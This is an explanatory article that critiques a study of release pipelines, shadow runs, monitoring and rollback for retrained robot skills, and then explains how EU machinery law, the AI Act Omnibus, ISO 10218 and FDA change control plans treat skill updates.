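In the sandbox, an isolated test environment, testers would first have the drawer skill open ordinary drawers, then test it with noisy position estimates and delayed commands. They would also try to make it exceed its permissions.

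In a shadow run, the current and updated versions of a skill receive the same inputs, but only the current version's commands reach the motors. If the updated version outputs a command to pull harder than a force limit allows, the software can log that command without applying it to the drawer. Engineers can also find out whether the updated version crashes or responds too late when it receives real camera images.

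The main weakness of a shadow run is that the robot never carries out the candidate's actions. Suppose the candidate aims 1 millimetre further left than the incumbent at every step. The incumbent keeps the arm on its own path, so after 30 steps the log contains 30 differences of 1 millimetre. If the candidate controlled the arm and didn't correct itself, the errors would add up to 3 centimetres, enough to miss a drawer handle. A shadow run also can't show how the candidate would recover from a slipped grasp.

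Large differences between the versions can also be harmless. If the incumbent reaches around the left side of a vase and the candidate would go around the right, their commands differ greatly, but both routes may be safe. A limit based only on the size of the difference would stop a good candidate here and allow the bad one in the previous example.

Qin and colleagues tested shadow runs in simulation. On average, the sandbox flagged 24 policy problems, 18 timeouts and 6 recovery problems per run of the experiment, but no unstable retrying. The shadow stage detected another 17 policy problems, 8 cases of unstable retrying and some more timeouts. Qin and colleagues attribute 40% of all detections to the shadow stage.

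The retries are surprising, because a candidate can retry only after one of its own attempts has failed. The shadow run probably takes place in simulation, since a comparison table elsewhere in the paper lists it under "parallel simulator". If the candidate acts in a simulated copy of the scene, it can observe the results of its actions, and so can retry. But with a real robot, those results would be only as accurate as the simulator, which is least reliable at modeling contact.

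The 40% is also a share of detections, not of candidates. The detections listed above already add up to 73 per run, but the candidate pool contained 24 faulty versions, so one faulty version could account for several detections. By the paper's estimate, removing the shadow run would reduce the share of faulty candidates caught from 75% to 66.7%, a difference of two candidates out of 24.

### Activation and monitoring

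The conditions for activating an updated skill depend on where the robot works. The same drawer skill might go straight into use in a simulator, need a rollback ready on a real robot, and need a person's approval in a shared kitchen. Switching versions can also be difficult while the robot is moving. Qin and colleagues describe LITHE, a system that can replace control code in a loop running 1,000 times a second without interrupting it. LITHE addresses how to switch versions, while their pipeline is for deciding whether to switch.

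Once the updated skill is active, the monitor can let it continue, restrict it, refer the decision to a person or start a rollback. The monitor collects evidence from the robot's actual work, but it can't detect a rise in violations until some have happened.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot performs 500 tasks a day and an update raises its violation rate from 1% to 2%. The engineers set an alarm to go off when there are ten violations in a day. It would go off by mistake on about 3% of days with the old version, and on about 54% of days with the new one. The engineers would therefore take nearly two days on average to detect the problem. By then the robot would have broken a rule about 18 times, around twice as many as with the old version. That may be acceptable if the violations only dent boxes, but not if they injure people.

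### The upgrade comparison

In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues compared three ways of handling updates over six rounds. The static system kept its original skills, the unchecked system activated every candidate immediately, and the governed system used the full pipeline. They used skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects, built faults into some of the candidates, and ran the experiment with 15 random seeds.

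| Final round, average of 15 runs | Static | Unchecked | Governed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations, as a share of activated candidates | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes with a policy violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The governed system avoided the rise in violations but also lost most of the improvement in success. Unchecked updates raised success by 7.4 points over the static system, while governed updates raised it by 1.9 points, about a quarter as much. This contradicts the claim that governance "preserves most of the upgrade benefit".

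The difference in success between the unchecked and governed systems was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 11.2 points under governance to a gain of 0.6. Qin and colleagues accept that the loss may be real and estimate that they would need 25 to 30 seeds to detect a difference of this size reliably. The differences in unsafe activations (p = 0.003) and policy violations (p = 0.016) were significant.

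The 60% figure is an average over the 15 unchecked runs. Its spread across runs is as large as it can be for that average, so every run scored either 0% or 100%, and nine of the 15 ended with an unsafe candidate. The rate had reached 100% in round four before ending at 60%.

An unchecked system activates every candidate it receives, so its unsafe rate depends heavily on how many faulty candidates the experimenters supply. In the pool used for the screening test, 24 of 42 candidates (57%) were faulty. If the upgrade rounds drew from a similar mix, a final rate near 60% would be unsurprising. If a robot's ordinary retraining seldom produced a dangerous skill, its unsafe rate without checks would be much lower, and the pipeline would prevent fewer unsafe activations.

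The governed system had no unsafe activations, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Fifteen runs of six rounds allow at most 90 activations. Even if these were independent, the formula for tests with no failures would give an upper limit of at least 3.3% on the unsafe activation rate, and that limit would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

### How well the checks were tested

In the screening test, the compatibility checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 benign ones. The experimenters had designed eight faults and applied each to all three skills. The scores were identical across the skills, so the strength of the evidence is closer to that of six out of eight than 18 out of 24.

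Each type of fault also matched one of the checks. Candidates with changed interfaces scored 0.50 on the interface check, far below the minimum of 0.95, while benign candidates scored 1.00. The policy check stopped candidates with expanded permissions, and the behaviour check stopped those with worse behaviour. These results show that the software can detect the problems it was built to detect. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest testing faults that arise during ordinary training.

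The recovery check has even less support, because it didn't stop any candidates. The experimental plan included candidates with damaged recovery, but the screening results contain six "marginal" candidates instead. Those six scored about 0.97 for recovery, well above the limit of 0.80, and all passed.

The paper reports a "false accept rate" of 0%, defined as the share of faulty candidates that become active. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper says that later stages caught the six marginal candidates. The rate could be 0% if the sandbox and shadow run caught all six, but the paper also credits monitoring, which starts only after activation. The paper explains the 0% by noting that screening accepted every benign candidate, which is a different measure.

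The same term causes a bigger problem in a test of the three settings, where the pipeline caught every faulty candidate, yet the "false accept rate" was 54.4% in simulation, 58.9% under strict limits and 64.4% in the setting shared with people. Qin and colleagues attribute the increase to stricter limits, which reject more candidates, including benign ones.

These figures actually appear to be the rates at which the pipeline wrongly rejected benign candidates. They match 49, 53 and 58 rejections out of 90 benign candidates (18 in each of five runs), and no whole number of the 120 faulty candidates would give the same percentages. If this reading is right, the pipeline rejected more than half of the good updates even in its most permissive setting, which could help explain why success improved so little.

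Screening stopped only 37.5% of faulty candidates when Qin and colleagues lowered all four limits by 10%, but it stopped all of them when they raised the limits by 10%. The unsafe activation rate was zero in every case, so the later stages must have prevented unsafe activations under the lower limits, unless the planted faults did no harm in those runs. The paper reports no benign rejections under the higher limits and does not explain why, although raising the interface limit of 0.95 by 10% gives 1.045, which is higher than any benign candidate's score.

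Qin and colleagues also estimated what each stage contributes by removing it. They ran only the complete pipeline and the unchecked system, and calculated results for the other six configurations from recorded data. Some of the calculated results are inconsistent. Removing the recovery check lowers the share of faulty candidates caught from 75% to 70.8%, although that check stopped none in the screening test. With only the interface and policy checks left, 50% of faulty candidates are caught and 25% become active, which leaves 25% unaccounted for because no later stage remains to stop them.

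The paper reports that reruns of two of the calculated versions showed differences of less than 2 points, but elsewhere it lists reruns of the same two versions as future work. The calculated rows are therefore weak evidence for the value of any single stage.

It is also unclear how much of the comparison used physics simulation. Qin and colleagues say they used PyBullet, a physics simulator, and that evaluating one candidate took about 2 to 5 seconds. But they also report that five rounds of all three systems took 89 milliseconds per seed in what they call the "simulated environment", which is too short to have included the PyBullet evaluations. If the main results came from this faster environment, those results reflect how the pipeline handles programmed fault scores more than how an arm behaves.

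### The withdrawn safety claim

The pipeline also builds on earlier work by the same group, including *Learning Without Losing Identity* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). That paper's main safety claim was that a robot's skills could improve over 20 rounds with no safety violations. Qin, Luan and colleagues withdrew the claim in a revised version, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, because the shield had kept the robot from completing any task.

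The figures in *Governed Capability Evolution* come from a separate test system, so the withdrawal doesn't change them. The pipeline takes its version registry, behaviour summary and basic idea of gated release from the earlier paper, and none of these depends on the shield. But Qin and colleagues also cite that paper as showing that improving skills is not enough without active runtime constraints, and the revised results no longer support that claim.

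The pipeline paper also describes the earlier result as a rise in task success from 62% to 78% over five rounds. *Learning Without Losing Identity* reports a rise from 32.4% to 57.6% over its first five rounds.

In the revision, Qin and colleagues report that their earlier software lacked an interface check and several recovery routines that were in their design. The release pipeline is a different program, but engineers who want to use it would be wise to compare its public code with the paper first.

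### What a rollback leaves behind

To test rollback, Qin and colleagues activated updated skills in simulation and then disturbed the robot with sensor noise, unfamiliar object positions, delayed commands or all three. The system returned to a safe working state in 191 of 240 attempts (79.6%). It failed in the other 49 even though the simulator could instantly restore an earlier physical state, which no real robot can do.

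The test also provides little evidence about reversing a bad skill. If a faulty sensor causes the problem, the old version will receive the same noisy readings, so restoring it doesn't remove the cause, though it may cope better. A more direct test would activate a harmful candidate, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how often switching back ended the harm. The peg experiment described earlier came closer to this with its planted regressions, but it measured reward instead of safety.

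Reverting software doesn't repair physical damage, and Luo and colleagues point out that it can't undo wear either. If the new drawer skill has bent a handle, the old skill may fail to open the drawer, even though it worked before the update, because it has never encountered the handle in that shape.

Replacing hardware can also make the old version unsuitable. Suppose engineers fit a softer gripper and retrain the grasp skill for it. If the retrained skill turns out unsafe, going back to the previous version restores settings for a gripper the robot no longer has. The engineers may then need a third option, such as stopping the robot until they have a new candidate.

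Some software changes may also survive the rollback. In the peg experiment, Qin and colleagues restored the old skill weights, but each skill's record of its best performance could still refer to the version they had removed. Restoring the old weights also would not remove corrections a robot had stored while the bad candidate was active, or take the candidate's runs out of the data used to train the next version. A full rollback would have to cover the weights, action scale, stored corrections, monitor limits and training data, while keeping the logs needed to explain what went wrong.

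The timing of a rollback also matters. An arm may be holding a pan of hot oil when the monitor raises an alarm. If the old skill is designed to start with an empty gripper, switching to it immediately could be more dangerous than letting the new one finish. The system needs a safe way to put the pan down first, and engineers can test that before release by triggering rollbacks at different points in the task.

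### When there are no separate skills

One objection to this approach is that many robots now use a single end-to-end model, such as a vision-language-action model, which has no separate drawer skill to register, compare or roll back. Qin and colleagues call this the strongest argument against their architecture.

They reply that end-to-end models also have versions. Engineers fine-tune them on new data and replace the old weights, and each new set of weights can go through the pipeline as a candidate. The interface check would compare the model's inputs and outputs, the behaviour check would compare recorded runs, and the recovery check would test whether the robot can still handle the new model's failures.

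This reply works for the sandbox, monitoring and activation stages, which don't require separate skills, but is less convincing for the policy check. Engineers can list what a short program may do but not every way a large network might move an arm, so it is unclear how they would calculate the share of actions that the rules cover.

Testing and rollback also become less precise. Engineers would have to retest every task, as with any skills that share a network. If pouring improves but wiping becomes dangerous, restoring the old model also loses the better pouring. With separate skills, engineers might restore only the old wiping skill. A possible compromise is to activate the new model but block wiping until it is fixed.

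Qin and colleagues also argue that most robots in use still have separate skills, and that many systems combine a general model with specialised modules. Their evidence for the first claim is thin. They cite SayCan, a 2022 system that divides plans into skills, and the Open X-Embodiment dataset, which groups its data by skill. But a model trained on grouped data doesn't necessarily keep the skills separate, and they also cite the Open X-Embodiment work for Octo, one of their examples of an end-to-end model. They give no source for their statement that industrial robots typically combine individually validated modules.

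Separate modules can also perform worse than a single policy, as four rotating policies did in the step-counter experiment. But Qin and colleagues explain that each of the four had learned the whole task, so the result is limited evidence against skills that specialise in part of it.

### From one robot to a fleet

Research systems that improve themselves don't always have a way to reject or reverse an update. Qin and colleagues compared several such systems with their own. ENPIRE and REVOLVE use results from real robots to retrain policies, but neither reports a promotion gate or a rollback. AgenticRobotics has a gate and measures how often it wrongly promotes a candidate, but reports no way to reverse a bad update once it is in use. These are development systems, so they don't show what companies do before updating robots at customers' sites.

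The pipeline study doesn't cover fleets either. Qin and colleagues tested a single simulated system and left staged release across several robots for future work. They suggest that engineers could use existing software tools to register versions, control which are active and switch back to earlier ones, but would need their own tools for physical tests. Monitoring an error rate, as engineers do for a web server, would not show that a gripper was squeezing too hard.

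A fleet makes one kind of canary release possible, because different robots can run different versions. Suppose a company has 100 warehouse robots, each performing 200 tasks a day, and an update raises the violation rate from 1% to 2%. If only five robots receive the update, they complete 1,000 tasks a day and need a little over two days to reach the 2,300 tasks required for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The update would cause about 23 extra violations in that time, compared with about 460 if all 100 robots received it.

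The company would have to choose the five robots carefully. If they all worked in a quiet aisle, the test could miss violations that happen only near people. If they had newer grippers than the rest of the fleet, the engineers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the update or the hardware. Choosing robots at random from each type of site and hardware would help. The other robots at those sites would keep running the old version for comparison. For a skill that could seriously injure somebody, five robots may be too many for a first release, so the engineers might start with one in a fenced area.

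## What standards and law require when a robot's skills change

A company that sends a retrained grasp skill to five warehouse robots may have to find out whether the law now treats them as new machines. In Europe, that depends on who made the update, whether the robot's maker had planned for it, and what extra protection people need afterwards. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It will apply from 20 January 2027, and a 2006 directive remains in force until then. Some older guides give the date as 14 January because, as IBF Solutions notes, it was later corrected. A second law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery.

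| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 October 2026 | Deadline for EU countries to report their penalties for breaking the Machinery Regulation |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

### When an update is a substantial modification

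Before selling a machine in the EU, its manufacturer must assess the risks, show that the machine meets the safety requirements (a process called conformity assessment) and attach the CE mark. Most later changes don't require anyone to repeat this process, but a substantial modification does. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
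2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose the warehouse's own engineers retrain the grasp skill, the maker hadn't planned for this, and episodes with excessive force rise from 1% to 2%. The update meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what the arm squeezes, because the Regulation's safety annex defines risk in terms of injury and damage to health. Squeezing a person's hand would count, but crushing cardboard probably wouldn't.

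The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. If the arm's existing force limiter still protects people well enough, the update isn't a substantial modification, even though violations have doubled. If the arm now needs a sensor that stops it when somebody comes near, and adding the sensor means changing the safety control system, the update is substantial. The condition depends on what protection the change requires, so the company can't avoid it by leaving the sensor out. The definition gives no numerical threshold, so competent engineers could disagree about whether a rise from 1% to 2% requires new protection.

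This definition covers only machines already on the market or in use. If the manufacturer installs the retrained skill on robots it has not yet sold, those robots must meet the safety requirements like any other new product, whether or not the change is substantial.

### Who is responsible for a skill the maker never tested

A person or company that carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine. In the sensor example, the warehouse company would have to assess the risks, prepare the technical documentation and declare on its own responsibility that the robot complies. If the robot is part of a larger production line and the change affects only the robot's safety, these duties cover only the robot.

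The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change doesn't meet the four conditions. A dealer who installs a new grasp skill before delivery could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties that a customer installing the same skill later would not have.

The law is less clear when a robot learns a skill at work without anyone deliberately installing it. The robot can't become a manufacturer because it isn't a person or company. The definition of a substantial modification is also unclear about whether a warehouse "carries out" a modification by letting its robot practise. Two other provisions put much of the responsibility on the original maker. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves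 in the way the maker intends. The maker must also build a machine with self-evolving behaviour so that it doesn't act beyond its defined task and movement space.

A maker that sells an arm that learns to grasp new boxes should have considered that the arm might learn to squeeze harder, even if the maker never tested the grasp that hurt someone. If the arm teaches itself to throw boxes, the maker may have failed to confine it to its task. But if the warehouse's engineers deliberately train it to throw boxes, against the maker's instructions, the case for treating the warehouse as the manufacturer is much stronger, provided the change meets the four conditions.

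A private owner who modifies a robot for personal use does not become a manufacturer, even if the modification is substantial. Some home robots may fall outside the Regulation, because it excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules on electrical and radio equipment. These provisions determine who must make the robot comply, but not who would have to compensate an injured person.

### Safety functions that learn

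Who has to check the robot depends on the distinction between safety functions and other functions. A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A monitor that stops the arm when the force gets too high is a safety function, but the grasp skill itself normally isn't.

Manufacturers can assess conformity themselves for most machines, including ordinary robot arms. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, when a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Depending on the procedure, the notified body examines a sample product, approves the manufacturer's quality system or checks each unit. If the learning system is built into a larger machine, the requirement covers only that system. A force monitor that keeps learning would need this assessment, but a grasp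 skill that keeps learning would need it only if it also performed a safety function.

The Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a monitor that engineers train once and then freeze, or only one that keeps changing in use. Examining a sample product also works less well for a monitor that keeps changing, because a month later it may behave differently from the sample.

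The Regulation requires the manufacturer of such a system to set the limits of its safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the learning phase. A kitchen robot could therefore store a correction to grip glasses more firmly, but it couldn't raise the force at which the safety monitor stops the gripper if that might injure somebody. The machine's parameters also mustn't change in an uncontrolled way that could create a hazard. The recomputed action scale described earlier, which doubled the movement a shield allowed without changing the shield's own setting, looks like the kind of fault this rule should prevent.

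### What the robot has to record

The Machinery Regulation contains several duties to keep records:

| What the machine must record or show | For how long |
| --- | --- |
| Which installed software it needs to operate safely | Available at all times |
| Evidence of changes to its installed software or configuration | No period given in that provision |
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
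| Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, if the machine has self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection |

Retraining the grasp skill changes the installed software, so the robot must collect evidence of the change. But the five-year log covers versions of "safety software", and the weights of an ordinary grasp skill may not count as that. If the arm injures somebody three years later, the log might show which version of the force monitor was installed but not which version of the grasp skill.

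Authorities can also request source code if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that people can understand, a definition that doesn't cover network weights. An inspector might therefore receive the code that runs the network but not the weights that retraining changed.

A self-evolving machine must also be correctable at all times so that it stays safe. Restoring the previous skill would be one way to correct it, but the provision doesn't require the maker to keep a previous version or test that it still works.

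### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Act defines substantial modification separately. In the version adopted in 2024, a change to a high-risk AI system is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

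That exception would suit a robot that retrains its skills, but it no longer applies directly to machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply, such as those on classification and some forms of testing. EUROGIP's explainer *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

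The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list does not include the article that exempts changes determined in advance. The Commission might still add a similar exemption, and the Machinery Regulation already excludes changes that the manufacturer planned. Manufacturers may have to apply that regulation without its new AI requirements for about a year and a half after January 2027.

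A grasp skill may not count as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, AI intended only for purposes such as automation or better performance does not perform a safety function. But the Omnibus definition of a safety component also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could include a grasp skill that crushes a hand. Under the 2024 text, a product's AI counts as high-risk only if the product also needs assessment by an outside body, and an ordinary robot arm doesn't. A self-evolving force monitor is therefore much more likely to face the new requirements than the grasp skill it monitors.

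### Robot standards and learned skills

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, both revised in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the robot application, which includes the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles and its task program. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 2 also applies to companies that buy the equipment and assemble their own robot cells.

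Because the task program is part of the application, retraining the grasp skill changes something that engineers have already validated, which is a good reason to repeat at least the affected checks. Part 2 has sections on validating protective devices, the settings of safety functions and the limits on contact with people. It also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the source of the 200-newton limit in *SafeVLA-Bench*. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. Unchanged hardware is therefore not enough to show that an arm is still safe beside people after its grasp skill changes.

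Neither part has a section heading about machine learning or revalidating learned skills. Part 1's requirements for the instruction handbook include a heading about changing or adding component parts. Engineers therefore have to work out how general validation requirements apply to a skill that may change every week.

Following the standard does not automatically satisfy the law either. CEN, the European standards body, adopted Part 1 without changes as *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), but under the Machinery Regulation, machinery that meets a standard is presumed to comply only after the EU lists that standard in its Official Journal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers in May to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and scientific knowledge until harmonised standards appear.

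Home and service robots need other standards, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public. ISO also has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively, such as humanoids. An update that affects balance could meet the fourth condition for a substantial modification, which includes needing extra measures to keep a machine stable. For example, a humanoid that learns to lean further over a shelf may need such measures. Its emergency stop may also need retesting, because the law requires a stop that creates no additional risks, and a humanoid that loses power while leaning could fall on somebody.

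### Agreeing on changes in advance

US law has a more explicit procedure for medical devices. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

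Surgical robots are medical devices, so their makers can use this procedure. A plan for a tissue-grasping skill might allow retraining on new recordings but forbid any increase in the force limit. It might also require each retrained version to pass a non-inferiority test against both the current version and a fixed reference version. A retrained version that failed the test or needed a higher force limit would fall outside the plan.

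The Machinery Regulation treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones, but its definition doesn't specify how detailed the manufacturer's plan must be or what tests it must contain. For an ordinary robot arm, no outside body has to approve the plan. A manufacturer could therefore claim to have "planned" for the arm to learn new grasps without having decided what would make a grasp unsafe.

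### The grasp update under these rules

The table applies the Machinery Regulation to several versions of the grasp update, assuming that the Regulation already applies and that the robots are already in use.

| Update | New tests | New conformity assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maker retrains the skill as planned | Needed to check that its risk assessment still holds | Not as a substantial modification |
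| The warehouse retrains it, and existing safeguards are enough | Needed to establish that they are enough | No |
| The warehouse retrains it, and people now need a sensor that changes the safety control system | Yes, for the skill and the new safeguard | Yes, by the warehouse, if the maker had not planned the change |
| The robot retrains itself within its intended task | The maker should have assessed the foreseeable hazards | Unclear if the learning creates an unforeseen hazard |
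| The warehouse also replaces the force monitor with one that keeps learning | Yes, including the monitor's limits | Yes, with a notified body, if the replacement is a substantial modification |

The column on tests is partly a matter of judgement. The Regulation requires manufacturers to estimate the probability and severity of injury, but its definition of substantial modification and its requirements for control systems don't set a number of trials, limit the rise in violations, or require a comparison with the incumbent. A manufacturer that released the grasp skill after 30 episodes without a violation would not breach those provisions through the number of trials alone, but it would struggle to show from so short a test that the risk was low.

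If the maker later has reason to believe that the updated robots don't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them. If the robots endanger people, it must also inform the authorities immediately.
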